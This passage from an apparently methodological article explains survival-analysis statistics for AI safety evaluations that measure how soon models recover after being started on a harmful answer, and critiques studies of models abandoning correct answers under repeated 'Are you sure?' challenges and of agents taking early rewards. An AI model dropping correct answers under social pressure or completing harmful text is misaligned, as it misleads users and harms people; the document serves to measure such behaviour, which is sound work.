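where *x* is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. The baseline hazard *h*₀ can have any shape, but the hazard ratio, exp(*β*), must be the same at every token. This is the proportional hazards assumption. If it fails, the estimate becomes a kind of average over the times at which events occur, as Royston and Parmar (2016), in *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials*, point out. The average then depends on the window. With a 100-token window, an evaluator would conclude that A recovers at about half B's rate, and with a 1,000-token window at more than twice B's rate. In one of the ovarian cancer trials that Royston and Parmar analyse, the overall ratio was a respectable-looking 0.81 although the survival curves crossed.

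Hazards are unlikely to be proportional when a test mixes requests that differ in how readily they lead to recovery. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, describe a hypothetical breast cancer trial in which treatment halves the hazard in each of two groups of patients. The ratio in the combined population still drifts away from one half, because the highest-risk patients leave the at-risk group sooner without treatment than with it.

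The same drift could make good safety training look harmful. If training doubled both hazards in the earlier mix of requests, where half have a recovery hazard of 2% per token and half have 0.1%, the overall hazard ratio would start at 2. After 100 tokens, the trained model would have recovered on nearly all the easy requests. Its remaining runs would have a hazard of 0.28%, compared with 0.34% for the untrained model, so the ratio would have fallen to about 0.8. Yet training would have helped on every request, and the trained model would have recovered in 58% of runs, compared with 48% for the untrained model.

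Dumas and Stensrud therefore prefer to compare the survival curves themselves. Other statisticians defend the hazard ratio, and *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* re-examines an influential 2010 critique of it. Because two language models can answer the same requests many times, a comparison can give each request its own baseline hazard, a partial remedy that is rarely available in medicine. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, use a Cox model with a separate baseline hazard for each scenario to compare how soon AI agents fail. In the training example, giving each type of request its own baseline would recover the true ratio of 2. This wouldn't help with A and B if the split in B arises by chance within each request.

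### Medians and restricted means

The median recovery time is the token by which half of the runs have recovered. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't exist for a model that recovers in fewer than half of its runs, and it can change abruptly when the recovery rate is close to half. A's median is 200 tokens, while B has none. If 51% of B's runs could recover instead of 50%, B would have a median of 170 tokens and would look faster than A. The median also doesn't reflect what happens in the slower half of the runs.

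The *restricted mean* is the average recovery time when every run that hasn't recovered by a chosen horizon is counted as recovering at that horizon. It equals the area under the curve of the share of runs still unrecovered, from time zero to the horizon. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose it as an alternative to the hazard ratio for clinical trials. It doesn't require proportional hazards, and it is defined even if no run recovers.

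For the ten runs that illustrated the Kaplan-Meier estimate, the curve stays at 1 for 20 tokens, at 0.9 for the next 20, at 0.7 for 50, at 0.583 for 60 and at 0.4375 for the last 50. The area up to token 200 is

20 + 18 + 35 + 35 + 21.9 ≈ 130 tokens

So in its first 200 tokens, a run spends about 130 unrecovered on average.

A weakness of the restricted mean is its dependence on the horizon. At 200 tokens, B has the better (lower) score, 121 against A's 144, because its early recoveries count for a lot. At 1,000 tokens, A has the better score, 280 against 522, because half of B's runs each add the full 1,000. The ranking changes at about 378 tokens. The change reflects a real difference between the models, so no statistical correction can remove it. An evaluator has to decide how much text matters, and could set the horizon at the length of a typical complete answer to the test requests.

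Royston and Parmar call a single horizon "too fragile" to base a test on, and suggest looking at the difference over a range of horizons. But picking the horizon with the largest difference after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence. In a trial of a treatment for recurrent cellulitis, a skin infection, the best horizon gave an apparent *p*-value of 0.0044. Royston and Parmar corrected for the search by shuffling the treatment labels many times and finding the largest difference each time, which raised the *p*-value to 0.015. With two language models, the evaluator could randomly choose prompts and swap the models' labels on all the runs from those prompts.

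Their final test combines this search with the Cox test. It increases the required sample size by less than 10%, but it loses some power when the curves separate only late, which could well happen in recovery.

### Pricing late recoveries

The restricted mean treats every unrecovered token as equally bad. Harmful text isn't like that. The first 100 tokens might be general remarks and the next 50 the instructions that make the answer dangerous. If *U*(*t*) is the share of runs that have not recovered by token *t*, an evaluator can give each token a weight *w*(*t*) and calculate

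expected cost = Σ *w*(*t*) × *U*(*t* − 1)

summing over every token up to the horizon. If all the weights are 1, this is the restricted mean. If all the weight is on token 33, it is the share of runs still unrecovered after 32 tokens, so a 32-token cutoff amounts to a very specific view of when harm happens.

The weights can decide which model looks safer. If all the harm is spread evenly over the first 100 tokens, B is better, with a score of 69 against A's 85 (lower is better). If the harm is all between tokens 201 and 400, A is better, with 72 against 100. *Time-To-Inconsistency*, a paper on whether models stick to correct answers, describes a measure with similar weights, which penalises early inconsistencies more heavily because they do more damage to users' trust.

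Setting the weights takes judgment, and the right weights may differ between requests. Before seeing how the tested models did, judges could read complete harmful answers to each request and mark how much each passage adds. The weights would still be approximate, because a model may present the same content in a different order. If the evaluator also publishes the recovery curve, readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

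The comparison should also penalize harmful completions. Suppose one model finishes a harmful answer in 30 tokens every time, and another always recovers after 60. If timing stops at the end of the response, the first model gets the better score. Counting a harmful completion as unrecovered up to the horizon fixes this, since that run will never recover.

In the recoded version of the ten runs, two runs have harmful completions, at tokens 60 and 100. The average time is 110 tokens if those runs are ended at the harmful completion, and 134 if they are counted as unrecovered to token 200. The arithmetic comes from work on restricted means with competing events, including *Cross-Sectoral Comparisons of Process Quality Indicators of Health Care Across Residential Regions*. The area under each event's cumulative incidence curve is the time between that event and the horizon, averaged over all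 runs. For the ten runs, the 200 tokens divide into an average of 110 still running, 66 after a recovery and 24 after a harmful completion. Counting the time after a harmful completion as unrecovered gives 110 + 24 = 134.

*The use of restricted mean time lost under competing risks data* (Lyu, Hou and Chen, 2020) builds tests on the difference between two groups' areas. In medicine, this area is usually called time lost because the event is bad, but here it measures time after recovery, so a larger area is better.

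If a model's harmful answer is complete at token 70, the user already has everything they asked for, and the extra text from a model that continues to token 200 may add little. The model that stopped at token 70 has still written less harmful text, so where that length matters in its own right, the evaluator can report the 110 and the 24 separately.

### Many runs from the same prompt

Runs from the same prompt tend to end alike, and the *within-prompt correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same chance of recovery and 1 if all runs from a prompt end the same way. With *m* runs per prompt, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

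effective runs = total runs / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

The divisor is called the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Effective runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 833 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 952 |
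| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 3,333 |

So 10,000 runs from 500 prompts carry about as much information as 950 independent runs, and more runs from the same prompts could never raise that above 1,000. Suppose one model recovers in 50% of its 10,000 runs and another in 52%. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points for the difference, which makes the gap look convincing. If each model has its own 500 prompts, the correct standard error is about 2.3 points.

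A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median correlation of 0.74, with a range of 0.59 to 0.95. Intervals that ignored this correlation were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate. These figures are for code generated at a fairly low sampling temperature, which makes a model's responses more alike. The correlation for recovery is unknown.

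The right interval also depends on the question. For a claim about only those 99 problems, differences in difficulty aren't a source of error, and the pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary. Safety evaluators usually want to know about requests they haven't tested, so they need the wider interval.

The same study derives the most efficient number of runs per prompt. In terms of the correlation, it is

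√[(1 − ρ) / ρ × cost of a new prompt / cost of a run]

If ρ is 0.5 and preparing a new request with its harmful opening takes as many resources as generating and judging 25 runs, the best number of runs per prompt is 5. Estimating ρ requires at least two runs per prompt.

For a single recovery rate, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error that allows for correlated results. Resampling whole prompts is easier for curves and restricted means, and Zhou and colleagues recommend it for repeated runs on programming problems. When two models are tested on the same prompts, the evaluator should keep both models' runs together for each prompt drawn and recalculate the difference between the models for each resample. This usually makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult prompt tends to be difficult for both models. If each model's restricted mean has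 a standard error of 4 tokens and the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 tokens, compared with 5.7 if the models had separate prompts.

Resampling can't make up for having very few prompts. *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* reports that resampling whole groups understates the variation, but only slightly unless there are very few groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum for a related method, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that standard intervals can also fail in small evaluations with grouped questions.

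### Time-To-Inconsistency

Two studies apply these methods to large collections of language model data. Both measure time to failure rather than time to recovery, in turns or steps rather than tokens.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* by Li, Krishnan and Padman uses 700 questions. After a model answers one correctly, it is challenged up to eight times, for example with "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The event is the model's first wrong answer. The data cover nine models and 36,951 turns.

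The researchers compared Cox models with two alternatives. An *accelerated failure time* model assumes that each variable multiplies the time to failure, so a multiplier of 2 means the language model lasts twice as many turns. A *random survival forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees and does not make this assumption. The researchers scored each method on how well it ranked conversations by time to failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and on the squared error of its probability forecasts.

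| Method | Ranking score | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861–0.868 | 0.343–0.344 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.869–0.874 | 0.175–0.187 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

All the methods ranked conversations well, but the Cox forecasts were poor. By the last two rounds their error was about 0.446, whereas always forecasting 50% would give 0.25. A good ranking score therefore doesn't guarantee usable probabilities.

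The study rightly tested the proportional hazards assumption, which failed for some of the main factors. The effect of an abrupt change between consecutive user messages varied over the conversation (*p* = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model). The evidence against the assumption was strongest for the terms that let each language model respond differently to such changes (*p* = 0.003), so a single hazard ratio per model would be hard to interpret. The researchers use the Cox ratios only to describe average effects.

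In both the Cox and the accelerated failure time models, abrupt changes were associated with earlier failure. For GPT-4o, the Cox hazard ratio was about 4.7. The finding that gradual change protects a language model is less certain. The study measures gradual change as the total distance between consecutive messages so far, which grows with every turn. The accelerated failure time models use summaries of whole conversations, so longer conversations may have larger totals simply because they are longer. The study also describes the quarter of conversations with the largest totals as high-risk, with a median of 4.2 rounds before failure, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

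Another reason for caution is that one version of the accelerated failure time model had a forecast error of 0.000 in round 8. Forecasts this accurate would be surprising, and the score may come from how the study treats conversations at the horizon, or from summaries that reveal how long a conversation lasted.

The nine models answered the same questions, but the Cox standard errors account for correlation only within a conversation. The researchers also split the data by conversation, so the same question could appear in both the training and test sets with answers from different models. Jiang and colleagues argue for keeping all responses to a question in the same set when the aim is to predict performance on new questions.

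### The delayed-reward study

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an AI agent chose to wait or to take the smaller reward, which ended the run. The researchers collected 84,540 runs from eight model families, with different personas and instructions. To analyze how long the agents waited, they used Kaplan-Meier curves, restricted means and a regression for the hazard at each step.

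Persona had large effects in the regression. The odds of taking the reward at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult. Letting agents see one another's choices made almost no difference. The Kaplan-Meier curves were more informative about the models themselves. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first few steps, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose both early and late. The pooled regression gives each factor a single odds ratio across all these patterns, so it can't show whether a persona mainly caused early or late failures.

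The summary figures are inconsistent. The study reports that 82.4% of agents waited to the end and that the median time to taking the reward was 17 steps. If 82.4% never take it, the survival curve never falls below 0.824, so the Kaplan-Meier median lies beyond the 20-step horizon. At one point Bogdanov and colleagues describe the 17 steps as the median among only the agents that failed, but that conflicts with their restricted mean of 16.47. Agents that waited all 20 steps alone contribute 0.824 × 20 = 16.48 to that mean. If half of the others had lasted at least 17 steps, the restricted mean would be about 18.

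A likely explanation is that the figures are averages over the 512 combinations of model and condition, which is how the paper labels a similar table. Averaging would also explain why the paper reports a failure rate of 17.6% when 14,025 failures in 84,540 runs is 16.6%. The study numbers its steps from 0 to 19, and a restricted mean of 16.47 would be possible if it counted agents that waited to the end as taking 19 steps. These discrepancies don't undermine the differences between personas, but they show why an evaluation should publish the counts behind its summaries.

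The regression also does not adjust for runs that share a prompt or for agents that can see one another's choices. With so many runs, its *p*-values probably overstate how well the results would hold for other prompts.

### What a recovery evaluation should report

- **How each run ended:** the number of recoveries, harmful completions and cut-off runs, with the observation window and the definition of recovery.
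- **Curves:** the cumulative incidence of recovery and of harmful completion for each model, with intervals from resampling whole prompts.
- **A restricted mean:** its horizon and any harm weights, both chosen before seeing the results, and a plot of how the comparison changes at other horizons. Harmful completions should count as unrecovered to the horizon.
- **The difference between models:** an interval calculated with both models' runs kept together for each prompt.
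- **Prompts and repetitions:** the number of prompts, the runs per prompt and the within-prompt correlation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend publishing this correlation alongside accuracy for AI agents.
- **Judge errors:** how often the judge misses or invents a recovery, and how far it misplaces real ones.
- **Data for each run:** the prompt's identifier, the length of the opening, the number of tokens watched, how the run ended and when it recovered. These can be published without the harmful text.
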